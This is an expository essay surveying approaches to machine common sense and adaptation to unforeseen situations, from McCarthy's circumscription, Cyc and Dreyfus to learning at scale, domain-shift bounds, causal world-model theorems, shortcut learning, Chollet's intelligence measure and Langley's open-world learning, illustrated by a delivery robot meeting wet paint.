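Actions also have preconditions, and nobody can list them all. McCarthy (1980), in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, illustrates this with a well-known puzzle in which six people must cross a river in a rowing boat that holds two. A listener proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge, because the puzzle doesn't say that there is no bridge. After the puzzler rules out bridges, the listener suggests a helicopter. The listener then objects to the intended solution because the boat may leak or lack oars, or a sea monster may swallow it.

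Each objection is easy to exclude, but there is always another. The same applies to the robot on dry stairs, which it can climb only if its battery has enough charge, no cable lies across a step, nobody is carrying a sofa down, and so on. A rule that required the robot to check every such condition would prevent it from ever climbing the stairs.

McCarthy's answer was a form of reasoning called circumscription. The designer writes that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and the machine assumes that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. With no information about a leak, it assumes there is none and concludes that the boat can cross, but it withdraws that conclusion if its facts later include a leak. According to McCarthy, convention makes the assumption safe in a puzzle, but it is only a conjecture at a real river.

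This lets the robot act without a complete list of obstacles, but some rule must still tell it that wet paint counts as one.

### Default reasoning and the penguin

Circumscription is one of several methods for reasoning with defaults, which are assumptions that hold unless there is evidence against them. The standard example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic*, is a bird called Tweety. If a machine is told that Tweety is a bird and that birds usually fly, it should conclude that Tweety flies. If it is then told that Tweety is a penguin, it should withdraw that conclusion.

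Classical logic has no way to withdraw a conclusion. As McCarthy explains in *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, anything that follows from a set of statements also follows from any larger set that contains them, a property called monotonicity. If the machine's rule is "all birds fly", learning that Tweety is a penguin and can't fly produces a contradiction. If the rule is "all birds except penguins fly", the machine must prove that Tweety is not a penguin before it can conclude that Tweety flies. The rule would also need exceptions for kiwis, chicks and birds with broken wings, and the machine would have to rule out each of them.

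A default rule avoids both problems:

If x is a bird, and nothing known shows that x is an exception, then x flies.

When the machine knows only that Tweety is a bird, it has no information that Tweety is an exception, so it concludes that Tweety flies. Once it learns that Tweety is a penguin, and knows that penguins are exceptions, the second condition no longer holds and the machine withdraws the conclusion. It can keep other default conclusions about Tweety, such as that Tweety has feathers.

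Defaults become harder to manage when they interact. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a case in which somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at a man called Fred. The default is that facts stay as they are unless something changes them. People conclude that the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. A simple formal version of the story also allows the gun to become unloaded during the wait, so that Fred survives. Each outcome involves one change after the loading (Fred's death or the unloading), so a rule that only minimises changes cannot choose between them. It took researchers years to find methods that give the right answer for this three-action story.

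### What Cyc attempted

Cyc was the largest attempt to write common sense down by hand. Doug Lenat started it in 1984 with a plan to encode 400 articles from a desk encyclopedia, along with everything a reader must already know to understand them, such as the fact that dead people stay dead. Lenat expected this to take ten years, but the project was still running three decades later.

Davis and Marcus (2015) report in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* that a public version of Cyc from 2012 held 239,000 concepts and about 2 million facts, most of them about which things belong to which categories. The version for researchers held 500,000 concepts and 5 million facts. By 2019, according to Brachman and Levesque, Cyc also had more than 1,100 specialised modules for drawing conclusions from its facts.

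Users of Cyc reported successes in improving web searches, answering questions and analysing intelligence. But Davis and Marcus found that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do, and that early in the project its makers seemed to have dropped the goal of encoding the 400 articles. Outside scientists who tried to use the research version found it badly organised. It divided its knowledge into more than 20,000 contexts, nested up to 50 levels deep, and some were almost empty. Cyc influenced AI research less than simpler resources such as Wikipedia did.

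This record is poor evidence for the idea. If 30 years of expert work had produced a machine that coped with ordinary surprises, its makers could easily have demonstrated it. But the record does not show that the idea is wrong, because without an evaluation nobody outside the project could tell how much common sense Cyc had.

Other projects collected facts more cheaply, but the quality was lower. NELL, a program that read web pages continuously from 2010, had gathered 89 million candidate facts by January 2015 and rated about 2 million of them as high-confidence. It assigned 99.6 per cent confidence to an entry that treated Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch as a single scientist. ConceptNet, which volunteers helped to build, recorded that both a cake and a cook are useful for satisfying hunger. Davis and Marcus imagine a well-meaning robot that acts on this entry by cooking the person.

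### Levesque's long tail

If writing knowledge down is so laborious, a developer might prefer to start with the commonest situations and improve the system until it handles 99.9 per cent of them. Levesque argues against this strategy in Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), an extract from a book. He imagines a collection of a trillion numbers. Nearly all are small, but 1,000 of them are around 100 trillion, which makes the true average 100,000. Somebody who doesn't know this tries to estimate the average by drawing numbers at random:

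| Numbers drawn | Largest so far | Average so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 934 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 1,000 |
| 1 million | 10 billion | about 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | about 10,000 |
| 1 billion and one | 100 trillion | about 100,000 |

Just before the millionth draw, the average seemed settled at about 1,000, but then a single number raised it tenfold. It held steady for almost a billion draws until another number raised it tenfold again. Levesque asks the reader to treat each number as the deaths a new technology would cause in one simulated year, and to suppose that it would replace something that kills 36,000 people a year. After a billion simulations, the new technology averages 10,000 deaths and looks much safer than the old one, but one more simulation makes it look almost three times as dangerous.

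The rule of three leads to the same warning. If a billion draws include no value of 100 trillion, such values probably make up fewer than 3 in a billion. Even at 3 in a billion, they would add 300,000 to the average. Testing can only put a probable upper limit on how often an unseen event happens, and the event's effect on the average also depends on its size.

Levesque chose extreme numbers, and his argument is weaker where something limits the harm from a single event. Under a spending limit, for example, no single purchase can change the average much. The argument also does not prove that people must write the knowledge down, since people who write rules tend to think of the common cases first too. Davis and Marcus give the example of a robot waiter that finds a dead cockroach in a wine glass. Few texts or rule-writers would mention this case, so the waiter has to infer from more general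 knowledge that it should not serve the wine. Levesque's argument therefore supports reasoning from general knowledge, whatever its source, rather than relying on memorised cases.

### What its supporters say is missing

Davis and Marcus count four parts of common sense as well understood: reasoning about categories, time, actions and change, and whether one quantity rises or falls with another. But they found little or no work on the everyday understanding of biology or social institutions, and no general way to combine the many kinds of plausible but uncertain inference.

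They also point out that an apparently simple inference can be complicated. In *The Godfather*, Tom Hagen has a severed horse's head put in Jack Woltz's bed. Viewers understand at once that Hagen expected Woltz to realise that Hagen had done it to make Woltz realise that Hagen could have him killed. Logicians can represent what poker players know about each other's cards, partly because they can pretend that the players think everything through. But nobody had a workable method for cases such as a teacher thinking about what students don't understand.

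Another difficulty is choosing how general a rule should be. Sticking a pin in a carrot leaves a hole, as does driving a nail into wood, but sticking a pin in water does not. A rule against driving on wet paint would not cover fresh varnish or setting cement, while a rule against driving on wet surfaces would stop the robot whenever somebody had mopped the floor.

Brachman and Levesque think that even a complete set of facts and rules would not be enough. They compare existing systems to calculators. A person supplies some facts, presses a button marked "INFER" and decides what to do with the result. The system has no goal of its own to use the result for. They want research on the whole agent, including how it decides when to use common sense and which memories to consult. They also want AI researchers to re-examine the work on remembered experience that Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank began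 in the 1970s in opposition to the logicians.

Brachman and Levesque concede a good deal to critics of the original programme. They accept that people learn most of their common sense from experience, and they ask how a machine might learn general knowledge of the sort that Cyc's staff typed in. But they keep McCarthy's demand that an autonomous system apply its knowledge deliberately, explain what it did and take advice.

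### Dreyfus on relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that Bar-Hillel's question about picking out the relevant facts had no answer within this programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. Relevance depends on context, so the designer needs rules for recognising contexts. But those rules must also pick out the relevant features of the situation, and which features are relevant depends on a wider context. Dreyfus concluded that the designer faces "a regress of contexts".

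Programmers have a practical reply, which McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. After each action, the program updates the facts that the action directly changes and leaves the rest alone. This is fast, but a robot that moves a cup and updates only the cup's position will be wrong about a spoon that was in the cup. McDermott argued in its defence that people make such mistakes too. The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered that pointing to human limits does not explain how to decide which facts a machine may ignore, because in principle anything could turn out to matter.

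McCarthy had sketched a method for this in 1958. The advice taker would look for facts listed under its exact goal, then under the general goal of getting somewhere, then under wanting anything. For a trip to the airport, this search finds the rules about walking and driving. It probably fails on the painted stairs, because nobody lists facts about paint under "getting to the fourth floor".

Dreyfus's argument is strong against any promise that a set of rules will always find what matters. It is weaker as a proof that rules cannot work well enough, since the regress may end in practice at contexts a machine can recognise, and how often a system misses something important has to be measured. However, rule-based systems succeeded mostly in narrow settings such as chess, where, unlike in unforeseen situations, designers knew in advance everything that could be relevant.

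### Choi on intuition and scale

The computer scientist Yejin Choi objects that logic was built for a purpose other than common-sense reasoning. *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence* (Choi, 2022) describes a drawing by the psychologist Roger Shepard of two monsters running through a tunnel. Viewers immediately infer that one is chasing the other, and that the pursuer is hostile and the one being chased is afraid. Yet the two faces are identical, and the story would change if the monsters were rehearsing a dance. People's everyday inferences are mostly plausible guesses of this kind, and a method that accepts only guaranteed conclusions would rarely produce them.

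Choi's larger complaint is that formal logic does not scale. Somebody has to supply the concepts and rules, but people combine concepts without limit, and rules written by scientists have repeatedly proved too narrow. Choi thinks adding probabilities does not help, because this only attaches numbers to the same small set of concepts.

The point about guaranteed conclusions applies to classical logic but much less to default reasoning, which logicians developed so that a machine could draw a tentative conclusion and later withdraw it. McCarthy also made an argument about probabilities long before Choi did. He wrote that people first think of the normal river crossing and consider bridges or sea monsters only later, if at all, so a machine needs a way to construct the normal case before it has anything to assign probabilities to. The complaint about scale is harder to answer, and Cyc's history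 supports it.

Choi still uses written knowledge. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built ATOMIC, a collection of 1.3 million everyday facts and rules in ordinary language, and trained a language model called COMET on it. COMET can respond to situations that ATOMIC doesn't contain. Given a sentence about Gary, who stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches, it inferred that Gary might want to start a fire. It also inferred that he had first needed to get a lighter. Choi presents this as a success, but it is an odd inference about somebody who has matches. The guess fits most fires, but checking it against the stated facts would have cast doubt on it here.

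Later work also reduced the labour of writing common sense down. Choi reports that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, helped produce a new version of ATOMIC that was larger, better and more varied than the human-written one. Brachman and Levesque are unimpressed by systems like COMET because they think these systems still mainly add to the stock of knowledge. Davis and Marcus, in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, likewise insisted around the end of 2024 that AI would need explicit reasoning about objects that persist in time and interact in space. They based this on a list of mistakes made by models that developers have since replaced.

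### Language models with a separate reasoner

Many developers now use a language model to turn an ordinary situation into formal statements and a conventional program to reason with them. Amazon Web Services released a commercial version, called Automated Reasoning checks, in August 2025. A language model translates a company's written policy into logical rules, which staff can inspect and correct. When a chatbot answers a customer, the service translates the exchange into the same logical form and tests whether the answer agrees with the rules. Mathematicians divide the work in a similar way when they have a language model write a proof in a formal language such as Lean and a program check every step.

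This arrangement partly addresses Choi's complaint, because nobody has to enter millions of facts by hand. It also keeps some of what McCarthy wanted, since people can read the rules and change one without retraining the model. In the delivery robot, a language model might generate a plan to leave the parcel at reception, and a reasoner might reject the plan because it breaks a written rule against leaving medicines unattended.

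Like a mathematical proof of correctness, the check is only as reliable as the requirements and assumptions behind it, and a language model's translation can introduce more errors. If the model's description of the landing leaves out the paint, the reasoner will detect no problem with taking the stairs.

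## The view that common sense comes from learning at scale

Supporters of learning at scale agree with Choi that nobody can write down all of everyday knowledge, but they think this is unnecessary because people leave traces of it wherever they write, film or act. People who write novels, repair manuals and complaints to landlords assume that wet paint sticks to whatever touches it, though few state this. A large enough learner could pick up such regularities from these traces, including some too vague to write as rules, such as how annoyed a building manager would be about tracks on the stairs.

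The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop building in simple accounts of space, objects or other agents, and build in only general methods that can find this complexity. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computing power. On this view, Cyc's staff could never have finished, however well they organised their work.

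### How training could help on the landing

A language model first learns by predicting text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word in a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word more probable. Suppose a story reads "he ran down the freshly painted steps and left a trail of". A model that has learned only which words are common will do badly here. To predict "footprints" here, wheel marks after a trolley, and paw prints after a dog, its parameters must capture something about paint. No one asks the model about paint during training, but capturing this fact reduces its prediction errors.

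Learning at scale works better if the training text varies. *Facts in Stats* (2025) compared networks trained on more and less diverse text. Diverse text produced internal features that kept a fact separate from its wording, and researchers could then retrain the last layer on repetitive text without losing performance. Networks trained on repetitive text from the start had poorer features. Training the whole network further on repetitive text also damaged good features.

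A trained model can also learn from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. One explanation is that the model in effect performs Bayesian inference about what kind of document it is reading. Suppose a robot's model considers strict and relaxed buildings equally likely. In strict buildings, 1 delivery note in 10 mentions a parcel left at reception, and in relaxed ones 5 in 10 do. If all three notes in the prompt mention reception, the odds that the building is relaxed are 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, to 1. The model should then predict that leaving a parcel at reception is acceptable, although it has never seen this building.

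According to *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), a model develops this general ability first only if its training tasks are diverse enough. Below a threshold of diversity, it memorises the tasks instead. Even above the threshold, the model eventually replaces the general solution with one specialised in the training tasks, though more diversity delays this. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also describes models that shift from generalising to memorising if trained for long enough. Both results come from simplified settings, but they suggest that more training on the same tasks can make a model less adaptable.

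Reinforcement learning adds practice in simulated buildings. Each run gets a score, and the training program makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. A robot trained in a single building may learn to take the second door on the left. If it trains in thousands of buildings with different layouts, that habit no longer earns high scores, but looking for a person when the route is blocked still does.

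Finally, a model can reason for longer before it acts. *Why think step by step?* (2023) explains the benefit with a question about the climate of France. A model may seldom have seen "France" near "oceanic climate", but it has often seen that Paris is the capital of France and that Paris has an oceanic climate. Writing down the intermediate step lets it use two well-learned links in place of one weak one. The robot could similarly infer that fresh paint is wet, that wet paint would mark its wheels, that its wheels would leave tracks on the stairs, and that the tracks would anger the manager. The whole chain may appear nowhere in its training data. But longer chains give it more chances to go wrong, since if each of four links is right 95 per cent of the time, all four are right only 81 per cent of the time.

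This is a partial answer to Dreyfus. Unlike McCarthy's advice taker, a language model doesn't need a list of facts for each goal, because the word "painted" can call up "don't touch" whatever the goal is. But nothing ensures that the right association comes up every time.

### New combinations of familiar parts

The case for scale relies heavily on the claim that most new situations are new combinations of familiar parts. The robot may never have encountered a broken lift, wet stairs and a box of insulin together, but each of them is common. With 30 possible obstacles, 30 surfaces, 30 kinds of parcel and 30 kinds of recipient, 120 parts make 810,000 situations. A learner that masters the parts and how they combine does not need to see most of those situations. McCarthy's general rules were also meant to cover many situations without treating each one separately, but here the learner would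 find the rules itself.

Experiments support this claim only under certain conditions. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), image models trained on data with little variety lost 27 to 95 per cent of their accuracy on combinations of concepts they had not seen. More varied concepts helped, but more data of the same kind did not. The paper also shows mathematically that if a model represents an object as the sum of separate contributions from, say, colour and shape, two examples of each colour and each shape can be enough for it to handle every combination. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found much the same for image generators. With a fixed number of training images, showing a model more combinations helped more than repeating the same ones.

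Reinforcement learning can also produce new combinations. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed from training every puzzle with a solution of the form A/B + C or a four-number extension of that form, yet the model learned to produce such solutions. A small model trained on puzzles with three and four numbers also solved nearly 70 per cent of five-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts.

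*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on basic skills helped little with harder tasks that needed an operation the model had not practised. It also found only modest gains when familiar formal problems were presented as everyday stories. This matters for the robot because real situations are untidy, and the robot must first work out which parts they contain.

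### What learning theory guarantees

Ordinary learning theory guarantees that a model's error on enough training examples will be close to its error in use, provided that both sets of examples come from the same distribution. An unforeseen situation breaks that condition. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what can still be said when the two distributions differ. For a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into two groups, they proved that

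ε(use) ≤ ε(train) + d/2 + λ

Here ε(train) is the classifier's error rate under the training conditions and ε(use) is its error rate under the new ones.

The quantity d measures how much the two sets of conditions differ for this type of classifier. Any two classifiers that the learner could have produced disagree at some rate under each set of conditions, and d is twice the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates under the two sets of conditions that any single classifier could achieve. If λ is large, no classifier does well under both. The full theorem has another term for estimating d from samples, which shrinks as the samples grow.

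Suppose a robot learns in an office to judge from camera images whether stairs are usable, and then moves to a clinic. It misjudges 2 per cent of the office images. The most revealing pair of classifiers disagrees on 5 per cent of images in the office and 15 per cent in the clinic, so d is 2 × 0.10, or 0.20. The best single classifier would be wrong on 1 per cent of the office images and 2 per cent of the clinic's, so λ is 0.03. The bound is

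0.02 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.15

The robot may therefore be wrong on up to 15 per cent of the clinic's images, although it could also do much better.

Suppose instead that the images look exactly alike in both buildings, so that d is 0, but 30 per cent of them show stairs that are dry in the office and freshly painted in the clinic. Any classifier must be wrong about those images in one building or the other. That makes λ at least 0.30 and the bound at least 0.32, however many office images the robot has trained on. To handle such a semantic shift, the robot needs different information, such as a reading from a solvent sensor or a sign it can read.

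Supporters of scale can accept the bound and try to make d small, since fewer conditions will be unfamiliar to a model that has learned from most of what people have written than to one that has seen a single office. But they cannot use the bound to show that they have succeeded. Engineers can estimate d from unlabelled images of the clinic, roughly by testing how well a classifier can tell the two buildings apart, but they have no images of conditions that nobody foresaw. Large networks are also so flexible that some pair of them may agree on every image from the office and disagree on every image from the clinic. In that case d/2 is close to 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100 per cent even for a model that would do well.

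### Equal scores, different behaviour

A good test score also doesn't show which of many possible models training has produced. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the training conditions. Which of these models it produces is arbitrary, and the differences between them may matter only after conditions change.

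They illustrate this with an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well. But if the epidemic runs its course, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and less than 5 per cent in the second. More early data of the same kind would not help anyone choose between them.

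D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of a standard image-recognition network that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On ordinary test images the copies were about 76 per cent accurate on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged about 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted how well it would do on pixelated ones. A larger model, first trained on 300 million images, was much more accurate on the pixelated images, but its copies' accuracy still varied far more on those images than on ordinary ones.

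The effect also appeared in a medical system that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten versions that differed only in the random starting point of their final training stage performed similarly on familiar cameras, but less similarly on a type of camera absent from their training data. Two delivery robots with the same success rate may likewise differ in how they recognise wet paint. If one relies on the paint's shine and the other on the decorator's sign, the difference will become apparent when the sign falls over.

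These models are old and small by current standards, but the argument applies to models of any size. Training can select between models only if they behave differently on the training data. More varied data rules out more models, and so do stress tests, which check behaviour under deliberately changed conditions.

### What an agent that copes must have learned

Some theorems assume that an agent already copes with change and derive what it must have learned. They concern causal models, which represent what would happen if somebody changed something, as well as what tends to occur together. A decorator's van outside and wet paint on the stairs tend to occur together, but driving the van away does not dry the paint. A robot that has learned only the association will wrongly expect dry stairs when the decorator comes by bicycle.

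In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision and receives a score for it. A shift is an outside change to a variable in the environment, such as fixing its value, and the agent is told which shift has happened. The agent's regret is the difference between the best achievable average score and its own. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent has no regret under any such shift or random mixture of shifts, then in almost every environment an observer can reconstruct the true causal model from the agent's decisions alone. The reconstruction covers every variable that influences the score. If the agent has a little regret, the observer recovers an approximate model that may omit weak causal links.

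The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering by usable stairs, 0 for trying wet ones and 0.8 for leaving the parcel at reception. An observer tells it that the decorator has visited and that, with probability r, somebody has since laid boards over the steps. Let w be the probability that a visit leaves the stairs wet. The stairs are the better choice when

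r + (1 − r)(1 − w) > 0.8

If the robot switches from reception to the stairs at r = 0.6, then w, the probability that a decorator's visit leaves the stairs wet, must be 0.5. The observer can infer this from the robot's choices between two destinations. With enough questions of this kind, the observer can infer the whole model.

Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, so good decisions require knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI that decides equally well across all such changes must have learned much the same causal relationships.

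The sequel asks what an agent needs in order to pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as a prediction of the probability P that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. They prove that an observer can recover P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

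where n is the largest number of successive steps in the goals that the agent can handle, and δ is its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. The observer again offers choices. Asked to bet on whether a sticky door will open at most k times in 100 attempts or more often, a competent agent changes its bet when k is near the true rate.

If P is 0.5, n is 51 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.1. The error falls as the agent masters longer goals, so no agent can be good at long and varied tasks without having learned how its environment works. This result does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. The two theorems together also show that an agent needs more causal knowledge to cope with a changed environment than to pursue new goals in a familiar one.

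The bound is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If P is 0.001 and the other values stay the same, the permitted error is almost 0.007, nearly seven times P. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent need not have learned about improbable transitions at all, and many unforeseen situations begin with such a transition.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems have the form "if an agent copes, it has learned the model", so they can show that a given system has such knowledge only after someone has established that it copes. For the 2024 theorem, this means showing low regret under changes to every relevant variable, and no benchmark tests all of those changes. The theorems also don't guarantee that training will succeed. Richens and Everitt argue that training for reward across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model,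 but the agent still cannot learn the correct one if the training data fit several models.

Both theorems also make simplifying assumptions. The first covers only decisions that don't alter the environment on which the score depends, though a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) extends it further, judging by that paper's title. The second assumes that the environment is finite with fixed probabilities, that the agent observes it completely, and that the agent doesn't act at random. Cifuentes (2026) removes the assumptions of complete observation and non-random action in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. Nayebi's result in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) needs only good average performance on a family of tasks, which is closer to what testers measure. But Nayebi also notes that no theorem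 of this type can show that an agent must learn distinctions its tasks never test. For example, an agent can do perfectly without representing whether paint is wet if no task depends on it.

Even when the knowledge exists, the 2025 theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes it, not that the agent plans with it or could apply it to a different kind of problem.

### The objection from shortcuts

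Critics reply that models often succeed by using shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right answer in training but aren't the reason it is right. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer very well, but patients who haven't yet been examined by a doctor don't have them.

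In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) give a more striking example. They trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions until its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. A network that had learned Newton's law of gravity should have predicted these forces easily. Instead, its predictions implied a different nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems, including one in which the force depended on a body's mass but not on distance.

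They also tested models of the board game Othello that nearly always proposed legal moves. When they trained such a model to output the board, it often got the position wrong, but the wrong position allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one, so the model had kept little beyond what its task required. An earlier experiment described by Richens and Everitt supports the opposite conclusion. Researchers altered an Othello model's internal representation of the board, and its predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even for boards unlike those in training.

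Language models also learn shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) finds that they associate particular sentence structures with particular topics, and do worse when a familiar structure appears with a different topic. The study did not include models trained to reason at length. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that misleading associations in training text cause confident errors that persist in larger models.

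The best reply is that shortcuts come from how a model was trained, not from a limit of learning. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) repeated the planet experiment with three changes. They gave the network positions as continuous numbers instead of sorting them into 7,000 unrelated bins, added noise to the training sequences so that small errors would not build up, and restricted the network to the most recent positions. With the first two changes, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had, and with the third it developed internal representations of Newton's forces. None of the changes gave the network the law of gravity, but the researchers knew which law they wanted it to learn, and nobody has that advantage in an unforeseen situation.

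Variety in training is a more general remedy, because a shortcut stops helping a model once it fails often enough. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tested this on artificial data. As the training environments became more diverse, a learner's accuracy at identifying the features that mattered rose from 20 to 100 per cent. Ten times as much data also helped, but less so once diversity was high. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that interpret images and text. Further training on examples of misleading patterns also helped with misleading patterns that were not in the examples, but it somewhat reduced overall performance.

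This reply is convincing for shortcuts that fail somewhere in the training data, but not for one that works throughout training and first fails in use, because nothing in the data counts against it. If clear-looking stairs were passable in every simulated building, the robot has had no reason to learn otherwise. Its designers could add painted stairs only if they foresaw the paint. Supporters of scale are betting that text, video and randomly varied simulations will include it even if no one thought of it.

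## The view that adaptation is a separate ability

Sooner or later a robot will meet a situation that neither written rules nor training prepared it for. Some researchers think designers should focus less on the robot's past record than on how much experience of the new situation it needs before it behaves sensibly. They doubt that this speed of learning comes with stored knowledge or practised skill, so they want testers to measure it separately and developers to build for it directly.

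In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason for the doubt. They suggest that machine-learning systems may remain fragile because the field's mathematics leaves out Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can assign probabilities to possible futures. They look to evolution for ways to make systems robust to challenges that nobody could predict.

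### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

The best-known version of this view comes from the computer scientist François Chollet. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence because developers can buy it, either by writing knowledge of the task into the system or by training it on unlimited data. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. In simplified form, its score on one task is

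skill × G / (P + E)

and its intelligence is the average of these scores, weighted by how much the tester values each task.

G, P and E are all measured against the shortest program that does the task well enough. P, the priors, is the share of that program the system already contains at the start. E, the experience, is the relevant information the system receives during practice and has not yet absorbed, on the same scale. G, the generalisation difficulty, is the share still missing when the initial system is combined with the simplest program that performs perfectly during practice. If that simplest program also does well in the test, G is zero.

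Chollet illustrates the idea with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both earlier points and copies the label of the nearer one labels it correctly. The simple rule resembles the shortcuts that critics of scale complain about, because it discards information that wasn't needed to fit the earlier points.

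Suppose two robots move to a new hospital with the same initial knowledge, and both end up delivering 95 parcels in 100. One needs 20 practice deliveries and the other needs 20,000. Let P be 0.2 and G be 0.5, and let each practice delivery contain 0.04 units of relevant information that the robot has not yet absorbed. E is then 0.8 for the fast learner and 800 for the slow one, because information that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again when it comes round again. Their scores are

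0.95 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.475

0.95 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 800) ≈ 0.0006

The fast learner scores about 800 times as high as the slow one, although the two would score equally on a test of finished skill. This difference matters when the hospital closes a wing and the robots need the same amount of practice again. At 20 deliveries a day, the fast learner recovers in a day and the slow one in almost three years.

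A third robot might come programmed with the hospital's map and rules and deliver just as well from the first morning. Its P is close to 1 and its G close to 0, so its score is almost zero. A buyer might still prefer it, at least until the building changes. Chollet does not present the formula as the only correct definition of intelligence, and a speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the paper, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by the word.

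No general method can compute the length of the shortest program for a task, so testers have to approximate. Chollet advises testers to fix what the system may know beforehand, choose tasks its developers have not seen, and compare how much practice systems need to reach the same skill. The permitted knowledge should be roughly what people are born with, such as the expectations that objects persist and that agents have goals. Chollet built the ARC puzzles on this principle, and their successor, ARC-AGI-3, applies it to interactive games without instructions.

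The formula also leaves out the harm a system does while it practises. A robot that walks on wet paint once and learns from the mistake would count as an excellent learner, even though it spoiled the stairs. Chollet mentions "risk efficiency" as a possible addition, and it would matter a great deal in a case like this.

### Detecting, diagnosing and revising

Most of what a robot already in service knows remains true after a change, so it does not have to relearn everything. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, sets out the problem of an agent that performs acceptably until a sudden, unannounced change makes it perform worse. From limited experience of the changed surroundings, the agent must find out when the change happened and what revised knowledge would restore its performance. Langley's example is an underwater vehicle for coastal waters that enters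 a region where unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers and strong currents drag it off course. Reinforcement learning could take millions of runs, and nobody has a simulator of the new region in which to do them.

In *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, Langley (2022) argues that agents should revise what they know instead of relearning it. Every learner needs assumptions that narrow the possibilities it considers, and stronger assumptions usually reduce the number of examples it needs. When a change affects only part of the world, what the agent knows about the rest provides such assumptions.

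Langley's proposed agent has four parts, which perform the task, monitor it, diagnose problems and repair the agent's knowledge. In the delivery robot, the performing part plans a route up the stairs and predicts what the robot will sense on the way. On the first step, the monitor detects that the wheel motors are drawing more current than predicted. The diagnostic part suggests that a motor is failing, the parcel is unusually heavy or the surface is sticky. To test these explanations, the robot backs onto the landing. The motors run normally there, which rules out the motor and the parcel, and the rear camera shows a white line behind one wheel.

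The robot now has good evidence of wet paint. The repair part changes one rule, from "stairs are passable" to "stairs are passable unless the paint is wet", and does not change the map or the list of phone numbers. The planner runs again with the new rule, and the robot phones the recipient.

This is roughly what a porter would do, but the robot has already marked a step and the landing. It also detected the problem only because its wheels dragged. With smoother wheels, it would have reached the fourth floor on time, and a monitor that compared deliveries with expectations would have recorded a success. Adaptation therefore does not close the requirement gap, because Langley's problem begins with a drop in performance, and an agent that monitors only its performance will miss any damage that measure leaves out.

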